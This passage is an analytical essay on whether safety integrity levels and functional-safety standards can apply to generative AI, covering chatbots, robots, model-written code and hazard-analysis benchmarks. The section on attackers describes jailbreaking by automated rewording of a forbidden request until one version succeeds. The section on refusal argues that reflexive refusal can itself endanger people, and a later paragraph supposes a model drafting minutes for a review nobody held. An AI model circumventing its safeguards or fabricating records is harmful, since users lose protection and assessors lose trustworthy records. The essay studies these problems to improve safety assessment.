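| A specified safety function | Only topic by topic | Possible for listed emergencies | Possible for speed, force and distance |
| A specific hazardous event | Too many to list | A patient with a listed emergency stays at home | The robot hits, crushes or burns someone |
| Countable demands | Only after somebody interprets every conversation | Yes, if clinicians review conversations | Mostly, for example each time a person comes close |
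| A safe state | Doubtful | Perhaps a handover to a nurse | Usually a stop |
| Harm to health, property or the environment | Only some of the harm | Yes | Yes |
| A fixed design | Rarely | Only if the model's provider keeps the version available | Possible if the model runs on the robot |

The medical chatbot's builders could write: "If a user describes crushing chest pain, the service must tell them to call an ambulance in its next reply." Like the sentence about the valve that opens at 2.6 bar, this specifies an event and an action, and a clinician could check whether the service complied. "Give safe medical advice" would not be enough because, like "keep the plant safe", it doesn't specify an event or what the service must do when it happens.

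The provider of a general chatbot could write the same sentence about chest pain, another about suicidal users, another about mixing cleaning products, and so on. Each of these functions would have its own hazardous event and potentially its own level, so the service would have a long list of levels and no single SIL. The list would never be complete, because people keep finding new uses for the service.

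Safety integrity levels don't cover some of the harm a generative AI service can do. IEC's definition of harm includes damage to health, so it covers a psychosis that gets worse. But a chatbot that invents a criminal conviction for a real person, or talks someone out of a valid legal claim, can ruin them without causing any harm under that definition.

The usual calculation also needs a baseline, which for the pressure trip is how often the vessel would burst without the trip. The vessel creates that risk, but people were suicidal before chatbots existed, and some may be better off for having one to talk to. The analyst could compare the service with no chatbot or with the same chatbot without its safety training. The first comparison might show that the service reduces risk even when it often fails, while the second would count every failure against it.

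The robot passes most of the tests, mainly because of its body. Its designers can specify a maximum speed near people and give that limit a SIL, whatever commands the language model sends. The language model would have to carry out any request safely, and the designers cannot specify that function.

### A million conversations a week

Now take one well-defined function of a general chatbot. When a user mentions plans for suicide, the service must respond with support and must never give instructions. If this happens in a million conversations a week and the function fails in one of every 1,000, it fails 1,000 times a week. To bring that down to less than one failure a year, the provider needs a failure probability below:

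1 / (52 × 1,000,000) ≈ 0.00000002, or about 2 in 100 million

That is about 500 times stricter than the bottom of the SIL 4 band for low demand.

The PFH table gives the opposite result. At almost 6,000 demands an hour, the function is in high-demand mode, and one failure a year is about 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is too lax even for SIL 1. But that table can ignore the demand rate only when failures persist, as when a trip breaks. A chatbot that fails one user goes on to answer the next and may fail again, so its hourly failure rate depends on how many demands it receives. Neither table was made for this situation, and an engineer who simply looked up the number could conclude either that the target is impossible or that no SIL is needed, depending on the table.

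Testing to the stricter figure is at least conceivable. Under the zero-failure rule, it would take about 156 million relevant conversations without a failure, which is three years of the service's traffic. The provider would have to keep the model unchanged throughout and have someone check every conversation.

One failure a year may be an unreasonable target, though, because a crisis line staffed by people would probably miss it too at this volume, and most failed replies presumably injure nobody. If one in 1,000 failed replies led to a serious injury, a limit of one injury a year would allow a failure probability of about 2 in 100,000, which is inside the SIL 4 band. But an analyst would probably struggle to estimate that proportion, because incident reports rarely record the failed replies that did no harm.

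### One user's risk

For any single user the same service looks much better. *Individual risk* is the chance that one particular person comes to harm in a year. *Collective risk* is the number of people whom the provider should expect to come to harm among everyone exposed. At one failure in 1,000, and counting every failure as dangerous, the figures are:

| Failures counted for | Relevant conversations a year | Failures a year | Measure | Band |
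|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user who raises the subject once a year | 1 | 0.001 | PFDavg of 0.001 | SIL 2 |
| One user who raises it every week | 52 | 0.052 | 6 in a million per hour | SIL 1 |
| The whole service | 52 million | 52,000 | 6 per hour | None |

The model is the same in every row. In the middle row, a user would see a failure about once every 19 years, while the provider would see one every ten minutes.

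Conventional practice mostly follows the individual rows. Ten million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, together run for 3 billion hours a year. If each car's braking function fails dangerously once in 100 million hours, the fleet will have 30 such failures a year. The function's ASIL still does not depend on how many cars the maker sells. On that precedent, a huge number of users does not by itself disqualify a chatbot from having a level, and the calculation that ends at 2 in 100 million is less conclusive than it seems.

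The individual figure is not enough, for two reasons. First, failures are unlikely to be spread evenly across users. If the model handles direct statements well but overlooks hints, a user who only hints may get a bad reply every week while thousands of others get none. The most exposed user, the counterpart of the most exposed worker in a plant's risk target, could face hundreds of times the average user's risk.

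The second reason is that all the users depend on the same model. An update that raised the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000 and was reversed after two weeks would cause 18,000 extra failures. Process companies set a separate limit for large accidents, and a bad update is arguably similar, even though its victims would be in different homes and might never appear in the same report. A workable target for a mass service would therefore need two limits, one for the most exposed user and one for all users combined.

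### Published figures for ChatGPT

A million relevant conversations a week is realistic. OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of weekly users who show signs of three kinds of trouble, and reports how an updated GPT-5 model responded to difficult test conversations. The head counts below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, which applies OpenAI's shares to roughly 800 million weekly users.

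| Sign | Share of weekly users | People a week | Desired response on hard tests, old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

The multiplication is correct, but the rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. OpenAI also cautions that such conversations are hard to detect and that small differences in measurement can change the estimates greatly. OpenAI puts possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million. A hypothetical detector that caught 99 of those 100 and wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms in the same million messages, so only one flag in 11 would be correct. To count demands, a chatbot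 provider needs another learned model instead of the gauge that engineers can use for a pressure trip.

The columns cannot be combined to estimate how often the service fails in use. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their high likelihood of producing bad responses, and it states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Multiplying the 1.2 million people a week who talk about suicide by the new version's 9% failure rate gives 108,000, but this is not a valid estimate of weekly failures. Nor does the 9% rate show that the service meets SIL 1, even though it falls inside the SIL 1 band for low demand. To calculate a PFDavg from a set of hard cases, we would also need to know how common each kind of case is and how the model does on the easy ones.

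A reply can also fall short of the desired behaviour without being a dangerous failure. One that comforts a user but leaves out the crisis line could count against the model, although it is much less dangerous than one that gives instructions for self-harm. Converting the score into a rate of dangerous failures would require a clinical judgement about each failed reply, and clinicians do not always agree. When OpenAI had experts rate more than 1,800 responses, agreement between them ranged from 71% to 77%. Some disagreement is understandable because the responses concerned serious situations. But it is usually clear whether a valve has opened, whereas a failure rate of one in 1,000 has little meaning if two qualified judges disagree on roughly one reply in four.

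OpenAI also estimates that, in real traffic, the update cut the rate of undesired responses by 65% in conversations about mental health and in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. These are large improvements if the estimates are sound, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. A 65% cut would turn a failure rate of one in 10 into one in 29, and a rate of one in 10,000 into one in 29,000, which is three levels higher in the SIL table.

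OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives more detailed scores and compares the 15 August version with the 3 October version. Each score is the share of replies that another language model judged not to break OpenAI's content policies.

| Test | 15 August | 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
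| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The mental health and emotional reliance scores match the post, but both August scores for self-harm are above the post's 77%, so the two documents probably used different test sets or scoring for that subject. The large jumps also deserve some caution because OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. The tests therefore include many of the old version's typical mistakes and may include few of the new version's.

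### Attackers, updates and unknown uses

Unlike the pressure in a vessel protected by a trip, a chatbot's inputs can come from people trying to make the safety function fail. Some users reword a forbidden request until one version works. If each attempt has an independent one in 1,000 chance of success, such a user has a 50% chance of succeeding after about 700 attempts and a 95% chance after about 3,000, and a short program can make that many. The user can then publish the wording, and the function may fail nearly every time for anyone who copies it. Because the failure changes the operational profile in this way, a failure rate that testers measured a month earlier may be useless.

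OpenAI's addendum includes tests with known *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The October version avoided unsafe output in 96% to 98% of these tests. The results are useful for comparing versions, but they cover only tricks the testers already knew. Manufacturers of safes also have to plan for deliberate attacks, and they rate their products by how long a burglar with certain tools would need to break in. A similar rating would suit a chatbot's resistance to jailbreaks better than a probability of failure on demand.

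The provider changes the service too. The two versions in the addendum are seven weeks apart, and OpenAI published the comparison 24 days after releasing the new one. If a company had built a medical chatbot on the August version and tested it thoroughly, the model would have become much better with distressed users in October and perhaps slightly worse with facts. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. The company's test results would be for the old model, and it would not know to repeat the tests unless someone had told it about the change.

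Even within one version, a user may not talk to the same model throughout. OpenAI mentions that it reroutes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This is a sensible precaution, like the backup controllers of conventional safety engineering, but it means that testing a single model is not enough to test the service. The tester also has to test the mechanism that decides when to switch models.

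The company that trains a general model cannot do the hazard analysis, because it doesn't know whether a customer will use the model to write holiday brochures or calculate drug doses. The customer knows the hazards but not the model. Makers of conventional parts solve this problem by publishing failure rates and conditions of use. An equivalent data sheet for a language model would need a failure rate for each new task a customer devises.

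### When refusing or stopping is dangerous

If a model is unsure, it can refuse to answer, which removes the danger of a wrong answer but does not reduce a danger that existed before the user asked. Providers often treat refusal as the cautious choice, but a father whose daughter has just swallowed some tablets needs to know whether to call an ambulance, and a refusal may delay him by ten minutes.

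OpenAI evidently agrees that refusal is not enough for people in crisis. One of its examples of a good reply is to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply gently disputes this, suggests ways to calm down, names a crisis line and offers to keep talking. So the safe state has to be actively maintained, like that of an aircraft in flight, by continuing the conversation and handling it well. The builders of a medical chatbot might create a better safe state by passing the conversation to a nurse, if one is on duty.

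Most machines are safe when they stop, so robots seem easier, but *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception. A household robot is delivering hot soup when a child playing nearby runs in front of it. The robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup splashes over the child. Giving the emergency stop a SIL would not prevent this injury, because the SIL covers how reliably the robot stops, and here the stop causes the burn.

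The soup is one example of a wider problem with open-ended commands. Car and robot makers normally begin a hazard analysis with a list of functions, such as "lift" and "drive", and ask how each could go wrong. A robot that accepts any sentence has no such list. Chen and colleagues' system, ARGOS, starts from the command instead:

1. It picks out the things and actions in the command, such as "child" and "deliver".
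2. It looks up their physical properties in a rule base written by experts. A child moves suddenly, for instance, and a delivery has to stay level.
3. A language model works out how up to three of these factors could combine to hurt someone.
4. The language model then writes a safety requirement, using the robot's physical limits and the relevant parts of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots.

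In the soup example, ARGOS produced a requirement to limit how hard the robot brakes when carrying something hot, even if a collision is possible. For a robot carrying a rose past a balloon, an ordinary language model only proposed a speed limit. ARGOS accounted for the thorns, which can burst a balloon at any speed, and limited the force of the robot's hand.

ARGOS generated 365 hazard scenarios from 48 starting situations. Three human reviewers scored 108 scenarios sampled from the competing methods, without knowing which method had produced each one. For finding rare risks, they gave ARGOS 7.3 out of 10 and the unaided language model 6.4. Scores within each group varied by more than 2 points, so this gap could be due to chance if the sample was split evenly. A language model that also acted as a judge rated the ARGOS scenarios 1.3 points higher than the reviewers did, which is a reason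 to trust the human scores more.

Chen and colleagues do not assign a SIL to anything, and their method would need additions before anyone could. It produces hazards and requirements but does not estimate how often a hazard would occur or how much risk reduction a requirement must provide. Good scores for the listed hazards also do not show whether others are missing. The number of combinations to check grows quickly. With 100 risk factors there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and an engineer who spent ten minutes on each group of three would need more than 13 years of full-time work. Chen and colleagues intend ARGOS to assist experts, which is realistic, but the experts could check only a small part of what it can generate.

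### Risk levels for language models

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) assigns each use of a language model in an engineering company one of four risk levels, from minimal to high, based on the combination of its *autonomy* and *impact*. Autonomy runs from 0, where the model only improves what a person wrote, to 3, where it acts with no human check. Impact is low, medium or high, depending on how much damage a wrong output could do.

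Otten and colleagues give the example of a tool that checks whether engineering requirements are clear and complete. It suggests changes, but an engineer approves each one (autonomy 1), and a mistake could affect later work (medium impact), so the risk is low. Another tool decides whether a law applies to a situation that the user describes. Its users are not lawyers and cannot check the answer, so Otten and colleagues rate it as fully automated and high in impact, and therefore high-risk, even though a person reads every answer. This approach treats human oversight better than assuming that a user can always override an assistant. By the same reasoning, a medical chatbot for the public would be high-risk, but the same chatbot for doctors might not be.

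Otten and colleagues compare their scheme with IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, matching impact to severity and autonomy to controllability. They suggest that exposure corresponds to how often and how widely people use the model, but their table has no axis for it. The scheme avoids the demand problem by leaving out demand, so a tool with ten users and a service with 800 million can get the same rating.

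Their levels also lead to different obligations from a SIL. A high-risk use calls for comprehensive validation, fallback mechanisms, explanations and the possibility of human intervention, but has no target failure rate. Otten and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet measure how mature an application is. A company can use their scheme to decide which uses deserve the most scrutiny, but not to tell whether that scrutiny was enough. The scheme does cover some harms that a SIL would ignore, such as the financial loss and damage to reputation in the legal example.

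### AIST's guidelines

The closest thing to a SIL for learned components is the set of AI safety levels for machine learning defined by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). According to Oiwa (2023), there are seven levels, four of which correspond roughly to the SILs. The level determines how intensively developers must manage quality. AIST also lists contributions to ISO/IEC TR 5469 among its achievements.

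AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023) explains how to find the level. If a functional safety standard such as IEC 61508 applies to the physical risks, its analysis takes priority, and the level that it gives to the software becomes the level for the learned component. This is the black-box argument as a working rule. In other cases the component normally takes the level of the whole system, with two exceptions:

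- If conventional software of sufficient quality monitors the component and corrects its output, the component's level is one lower.
- If the component neither contributes to the required quality nor interferes with it, it gets Level 0.

A reduction of one level is modest. Between SILs it would be a factor of ten, and a much larger reduction may not be justified if the monitor shares some of the model's blind spots.

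The developers then translate the level into requirements for nine internal qualities. These include how well they have analysed the problem, whether their data cover it, how accurate and stable the trained model is, and whether they can maintain its quality in use. Like a SIL for conventional software, the level prescribes care in development. This approach suits a camera unit that detects people, because its developers know what they are building and can collect the pictures they need.

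That assumption no longer holds with generative AI. AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントにおける AI の新潮流への対応*, an annex to the fourth edition of the guideline, points out that companies building on somebody else's model need information that only the model's provider has, such as the nature of the training data. AIST advises them to choose a provider that discloses enough for them to manage quality themselves.

AIST then wrote a separate guideline for generative AI, *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025). It applies to systems that use a general-purpose model, not to the model itself. AIST reasons that very few qualities are necessary for every possible use of such a model, and that a model with all of those qualities could still be unfit for a particular use. A system has a known purpose, so its developers can work out which qualities it needs. This approach agrees with IEC's principle that a SIL belongs to a function.

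The 2023 guideline has a chapter on levels, including safety levels, but the generative AI guideline does not. The generative AI guideline divides safety into restrictions on inputs, fail-safe behaviour and the ability to prove afterwards what happened. AIST largely leaves out malicious use, reasoning that a voluntary guideline has no hold over malicious people. The guideline explains how to meet requirements that somebody has already set, but doesn't propose what they should be. A hospital, for example, would have to decide for itself how rarely its chatbot may overlook a heart attack.

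Levels returned in AIST's *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026), which covers AI that takes images as well as text. According to *Establishment of an AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026), the guideline has four levels of "cross-modal correspondence capability", and developers first identify the level their system requires. These levels grade the ability to relate images and text, not risk reduction, though they could matter for safety in a system that reads X-rays.

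Under the generative guideline, a company can still use the older methods in one case. When it uses a general language model for a narrow recognition or prediction task, AIST notes, the machine learning guideline's advice on designing test sets and running tests applies directly. The hospital could have its model only sort incoming messages into "possible emergency" and "other". Clinicians could then check each answer, count the emergencies and measure how many the model missed, and a nurse could take every message the model classified with low confidence. Unlike an open-ended medical chatbot, this model would have a specified function with countable demands, though the hospital would still need to keep its version fixed and collect enough real emergencies to test it.

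## How is generative AI graded when it helps to build a safety function?

Engineers may ask a language model to draft a pressure vessel's hazard analysis, write the program for its safety trip or write tests for that program, even if they would never let the model open a valve. The model is then a development *tool* (usage levels B1 and B2 in TR 5469) and has no role once the vessel is in service. Its mistakes can still affect the finished product, so functional safety standards grade tools too. The grade depends on what those effects could be and, in some schemes, on whether the developers would notice the mistakes.

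### Three schemes for grading tools

IEC 61508 sorts software tools into three classes. UL (2024), a certification company, describes T1 tools as those whose output cannot contribute to the executable code, such as a text editor or a requirements tool that generates no code. T2 tools support testing or verification, so a mistake in one can hide a defect in the program but cannot create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that becomes part of the program.

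Car developers using ISO 26262 work out a *tool confidence level* (TCL) from two ratings, impact and detection. Impact is TI1 if a tool error could not lead to the violation of a safety requirement, and TI2 otherwise. Detection is TD1 if the developers have high confidence that they would prevent or catch the error, TD2 if their confidence is medium, and TD3 in all other cases. According to Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification*, a TI1 tool is always TCL1, while a TI2 tool gets the TCL number that matches its detection rating. A TCL1 tool needs no further evidence. Developers have to *qualify* a TCL2 or TCL3 tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for the planned use. Reactive Systems generally puts its own testing tool at TCL3, because most uses involve at least one possible error that people would be unlikely to notice.

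The aviation document DO-330 defines five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. The level depends on what the tool does and on the assurance level of the software it helps to build.

If nobody checks the output, the three uses of a language model come out roughly like this:

| The model's task | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a hazard analysis | T1 | TCL3 | Outside the scheme for software tools |
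| Writes code | T3 | TCL3 | TQL-1 for level A software, less for lower levels |
| Writes tests | T2 | TCL3 | TQL-4 or TQL-5 |

T1 seems too lenient a class for generative AI that drafts the hazard analysis. If the draft leaves out a hazard, nobody will specify a safety function against it, and no later test of the code will reveal the gap. ISO 26262 handles this case better, because its impact rating covers any tool error that could violate a safety requirement, whether or not the tool contributes to the code.

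### Checking the output instead of the tool

Developers would struggle to qualify a language model. ISO 26262 offers four methods: a record of past use, an assessment of how the tool was developed, tests of the tool, and development to a safety standard. According to itemis' *Tool qualification*, the ASIL determines how strongly the standard recommends each one. A company that rents a model over the Internet usually cannot inspect how the model was developed, and nobody developed it to a safety standard. Tests need a definition of correct behaviour, and AbsInt, which sells code analysis tools, notes that IEC 61508 requires a specification of what any T2 or T3 tool does. Unlike a compiler, a model that accepts any request has no such specification.

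New versions make this worse. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that developers have to requalify each new version of a tool, which is slow and expensive, and that language models change quickly. Even tools with a clear specification have this problem. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that proves properties of code, describes the tension between adding features and staying qualified under DO-330. It also mentions the usual alternative of treating the tool as a development aid and checking its output independently.

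If engineers compare every line of model-written code with the specification and test it thoroughly, they can argue for a detection rating of TD1, which lowers the model from TCL3 to TCL1 without anyone having qualified it.

This route saves only coding time, which can be a small share of the work. Suppose a small safety program takes 100 hours, with 10 spent writing code and 90 on the specification, reviews, tests and records. A model that wrote the code instantly would save at most 10 hours. If the reviewers needed five extra hours to understand code that none of them had written, the saving would fall to five hours at most.

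The check also has to be independent of the model. Suppose the trip must act at 2.6 bar of absolute pressure, but its sensor measures pressure relative to atmospheric pressure, which is about 1 bar. If the model misses the difference, its program will open the valve about 1 bar too late. If the same model writes the tests, it may well repeat the mistake there, and the program will pass. IEC's draft third edition distinguishes *direct verification* of a tool's output, which depends on no other software tool, from *indirect verification*, which does. Review of the code by an engineer is direct, but if a second language model does the review, it is indirect and the developers need a reason to trust that model as well.

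Model-written tests need their own check, because when every test passes, a weak set looks the same as a good one. Engineers can plant known faults in the program, such as a wrong pressure limit of 26 bar, and see whether the tests fail. If they do, the tests can catch those faults, but they might still miss a misreading that nobody thought to plant.

Some coding errors are easy to detect automatically. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) had five models write a checksum routine, which detects corrupted data, and compared the results for compliance with MISRA C++, a set of rules for using C++ in critical systems. A conventional analysis program can find many breaches of such rules, whichever model wrote the code. It would not find the pressure mistake, because the faulty line is valid C++.

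### SAFARI

A hazard analysis is harder to check than a program because nobody can run it. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how good language models' first drafts are. Its 3,000 cases come from real car projects in which certified safety engineers had analysed the same malfunction, unintended drive force, in different driving situations. Nine models had to describe the hazard in 1,000 of these cases and rate its exposure, severity and controllability, which together determine the ASIL. Each case came with three solved examples.

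The scores below are *macro-F1*, which runs from 0 to 1. For each grade, F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages these over the grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones. The right-hand column shows the scores for a short set of fixed rules, such as rating every case with a pedestrian or cyclist as S3.

| Rating | Best language model | Fixed rules |
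|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 |

GPT-5.5, the best model on ASIL, chose the correct level in 41.5% of cases. Wu and colleagues ran each model with and without an instruction to reason step by step, which made 18 combinations. The fixed rules beat 5 of these combinations on ASIL and 13 on controllability.

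In one example, a car is slowing down from 40 km/h towards an intersection while somebody crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated exposure E4, severity S3 and controllability C1, which gives ASIL B. The model gave the same exposure and severity ratings but rated controllability C3, which gives ASIL D. This mistake would cost the manufacturer money, but underrating a real hazard as QM is more dangerous. Across the nine models, 14.9% of the hazards that engineers had placed at ASIL A to C were labelled QM. The figure rose to 41.0% when the models reasoned step by step.

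The highest accuracy of any combination, 53.3%, also came from a model that reasoned step by step. This may be partly because QM is the most common label in the data, so a model can improve its accuracy by assigning QM more often.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are better suited to exploring hazards than to rating them, but their scores only partly support the claim about exploring. Another language model graded the descriptions, and its grades agreed well with those of human experts on a sample. The models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.200 out of 1 for the chain of events leading to the hazard, which is about 1.8 on the original five-point scale. Some of these low grades may be unfair, because in one published example the engineers' answer mentions a downhill road and the scenario printed with it does not.

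The benchmark covers only one malfunction, and the models had no special training for the task. Within those limits, it is good evidence that an engineer should not accept an ASIL assigned by a general-purpose model without working it out again.

### ChatGPT and four machines

An older model, GPT-4-Turbo, scored much better in a study of machinery. Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, asked ChatGPT to analyse a motorised gate, a driverless transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a printing press, and to suggest a required performance level, from a to e, for the hazards of each. Safety experts compared its answers with a published reference and sent corrections. Iyenghar reports an accuracy of 85% before the corrections (though the figures for the four machines average 81%) and 100% afterwards.

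The method guaranteed the 100% result, because the experts kept correcting ChatGPT until its answers matched the reference. A new machine would have no reference to match. The prompts also revealed much of the answer. One included an instruction to focus on the main hazard in the reference, which is crushing between two named parts of the weaving machine, particularly after an unexpected restart.

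For the transport vehicle and the printing press, ChatGPT first chose the correct level, d. When a second prompt asked it to take protective measures into account, it wrongly lowered the vehicle's level and one of the press's levels to c. The experts restored the vehicle's level because people would still often be in its path and could still be badly hurt. The paper's title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. The comparison fits these two cases well, since ChatGPT abandoned correct answers after a further prompt.

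Iyenghar estimates that ChatGPT saved 30% to 60% of the time, for example by analysing the transport vehicle in 35 minutes instead of 90. It is unclear whether the 35 minutes include the experts' corrections. Iyenghar and members of the expert panel worked for the same consultancy, so an outside panel would have made the ratings more convincing.

*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025), written for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, compares hazard analyses, safety goals and requirements from language models with those of experienced engineers on relevance, completeness and compliance with safety principles. Seldon concludes that the models can help with documentation, traceability and knowledge transfer but should not replace the engineers. In any comparison of this kind, a hazard that both the models and the engineers miss does not count against either.

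### The competence shadow

Errors in a draft matter less if a competent engineer finds them. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that reading the draft makes the engineer worse at finding what is missing from it. The paper describes four causes and gives each an illustrative value:

- The draft frames the problem, so the engineer considers only 80% of the possible failures.
- Checking the draft takes up 70% of the effort, which leaves 30% for an independent search.
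- Engineers doubt hazards that the AI did not list, and keep only 70% of them.
- Managers see how fast the AI is and cut the time for the analysis to 60%.

Siddique multiplies these together, so the engineer keeps 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 10%, of the usual ability to find hazards outside the draft. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of all hazards and the AI finds 65%. The engineer can then add only a little to the AI's list:

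0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

The pair finds 68% of the hazards, 17 percentage points fewer than the engineer alone. The paper compares this with three other ways of working:

| Arrangement | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| One engineer, no AI | 85% |
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineers do the analysis, AI only formats and cross-references it | 84% |
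| Engineer finishes an analysis, then asks the AI for gaps | 90% |

Siddique says that nobody has measured the four values in safety engineering and calls for controlled studies to do so. The supporting evidence comes from other fields, including an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI made people 19 percentage points worse at tasks beyond its abilities. This makes the effect plausible for hazard analysis, but its size there is unknown.

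The pair would break even if the engineer kept about 67% of the usual ability instead of 10%, so the size of the reduction matters. Most of the loss in the example comes from setting independent search at 30%. In the model, an engineer with 30% of the effort available finds 30% as many hazards, but in practice an engineer probably finds more hazards in the first hours of an analysis than in the last.

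Some of the arithmetic also needs correcting. Siddique states that reviewing a draft does no harm if the AI finds at least 74% of hazards, but the paper's formula gives a threshold of 84%. The 88% for separate work is for three engineers, and the same formula gives almost 88% for the three without AI. For one engineer and the AI, the formula gives 84%, which is less than the engineer finds alone, even though adding a second list cannot remove hazards from the first. The 90% in the last row assumes that managers allow the full time. If they cut it by 15%, the result drops to about 81%.

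The argument still exposes a weakness in tool confidence levels. A reviewer can catch a wrong entry by reading it, but can't catch a missing entry that way. Developers who claim TD1 for a hazard analysis because an engineer reviewed the AI's draft may therefore be claiming too much. Their case would be stronger if the engineer had made a separate list before seeing the draft. Siddique wants standards to assess the whole workflow, not just the tool, and suggests that assessors ask who produced the first version of each analysis.

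### Can a language model write safety code?

Some specialists think that model-written code cannot comply with safety standards at all. When asked whether it could satisfy IEC 61508, ISO 26262 or aviation's DO-178C, Ladkin answered on the mailing list in July 2025 that "the quick answer is 'no'". He pointed out that IEC 61508-3 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements, and said that nobody would take seriously a model-generated claim to have met them all.

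The natural answer is that an assessor judges the checked program and its records, regardless of who or what wrote the first draft. In the assessment templates from CASS (2023), a certification scheme for functional safety, assessors record which documents and clauses show compliance. IEC 61508 also already accepts code from tools, which it places in class T3. If engineers write the specification, review the model's code against it, test the code and keep the records, they appear to have done what the standard requires for code written by a colleague.

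The two positions are closer than they sound. Ladkin was answering a claim that language models would inevitably replace conventional code in critical systems, and he is surely right that a model's output does not comply with the standard on its own. The reply depends on people doing most of the work that the standard describes. Records are the difficult case. If a model drafts a test specification, an engineer can check it against the requirements, but if it drafts minutes for a design review that nobody held, the minutes are false.

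Better records of what the model contributed would help an assessor tell these cases apart. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis and built the resulting safeguards into it. The tool logs every call to the language model, records which version answered, and will not email a report that has unresolved errors unless an engineer gives a written reason. An assessor could use such a log to see what the model produced and when, but not how carefully anyone read the result.

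How well the reply works in practice depends on the amount of code. If a reviewer can examine 150 lines an hour, fully checking a 300-line pressure trip takes two hours, which is quite realistic. Checking a system of 100,000 lines would take about 670 hours, or four months of full-time reading, even if a model had written it in a day.

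## Would AI-specific levels or a safety case work better?

SILs fit learned components badly, so engineers could design new levels for AI. They could also rely on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case suits learned components better than the levels proposed so far, because the engineers who write one have to defend the assumptions behind their tests. They still need a target failure rate, and the hazard analysis used to set a SIL is still a good way to get one.

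### Levels designed for AI

The smallest change would be to keep the four SILs and add tables of techniques for training and testing networks. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the ExamAI project, discusses this option and says that, at each SIL, the new techniques should work as well for AI as the old ones do for programmed software. The project's researchers think developers could hardly meet this condition in practice. For SIL 4, the techniques would have to keep dangerous failures below one in 10,000 demands.

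*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) proposes a separate grade, the AI-SIL. Analysts first divide a function into conventional parts and AI parts. For each AI part, they combine the SIL with two ratings of the task's complexity, *entropy* for the inputs and *non-determinism* for the outputs. The resulting AI-SIL determines how rigorous the development methods must be.

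Suppose the fitted line that estimates pressure from temperature and the camera unit that detects people both serve SIL 2 functions. A failure of either could be equally serious, but the camera unit would presumably get the more demanding AI-SIL because it processes millions of pixel values, while the line converts one number into another. AI-SILs improve on TR 5469's technology classes, which leave out the SIL. An open-ended chatbot would still have no AI-SIL, because the method starts from a SIL, which the chatbot lacks.

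Diemert and colleagues illustrate the scheme with examples from cars, aviation and medicine. Such examples can show that analysts are able to assign the levels, but not that components built to a higher AI-SIL fail less often.

The German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61 treats AI as a third technology beside hardware and software. *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020) describes the framework behind it. Designers give each requirement a *trustworthiness performance level*, a single grade that can reflect safety, security, privacy, usability and more. They then follow an *AI blueprint*, which AI Standards Hub (2022) describes as a building block for the development process of one type of AI. At the end of the blueprint, the developers deliver the component with a figure called λ_AI.

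In hardware, λ is a failure rate, and engineers add these rates to get a PFH. Putzer and Wozniak call λ_AI a "confidence level" that is conceptually similar, but a failure rate is the number of failures per hour, while a confidence level is how sure engineers are of a claim, such as that the rate is below some limit. Putzer and Wozniak left the definition of λ_AI to later papers, and Braband and Schäbe complained that the proposal had no concise one.

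Even if λ_AI were clearly defined, a manufacturer that printed it on a data sheet would also have to state the number and kind of demands, because a person detector misses more people per hour when it has more people to detect.

The rule has six parts and almost 600 pages. When the last part came out, the working group's co-chair Ralph Welge admitted gaps in the verification methods in VDE's *Trustworthy AI* (2023), and the group asked industry to try the rule out. VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025) is the English edition of Part 5, which covers the technology level, and VDE lists it as valid. Companies can therefore use the rule, but they have to find some of the test methods themselves.

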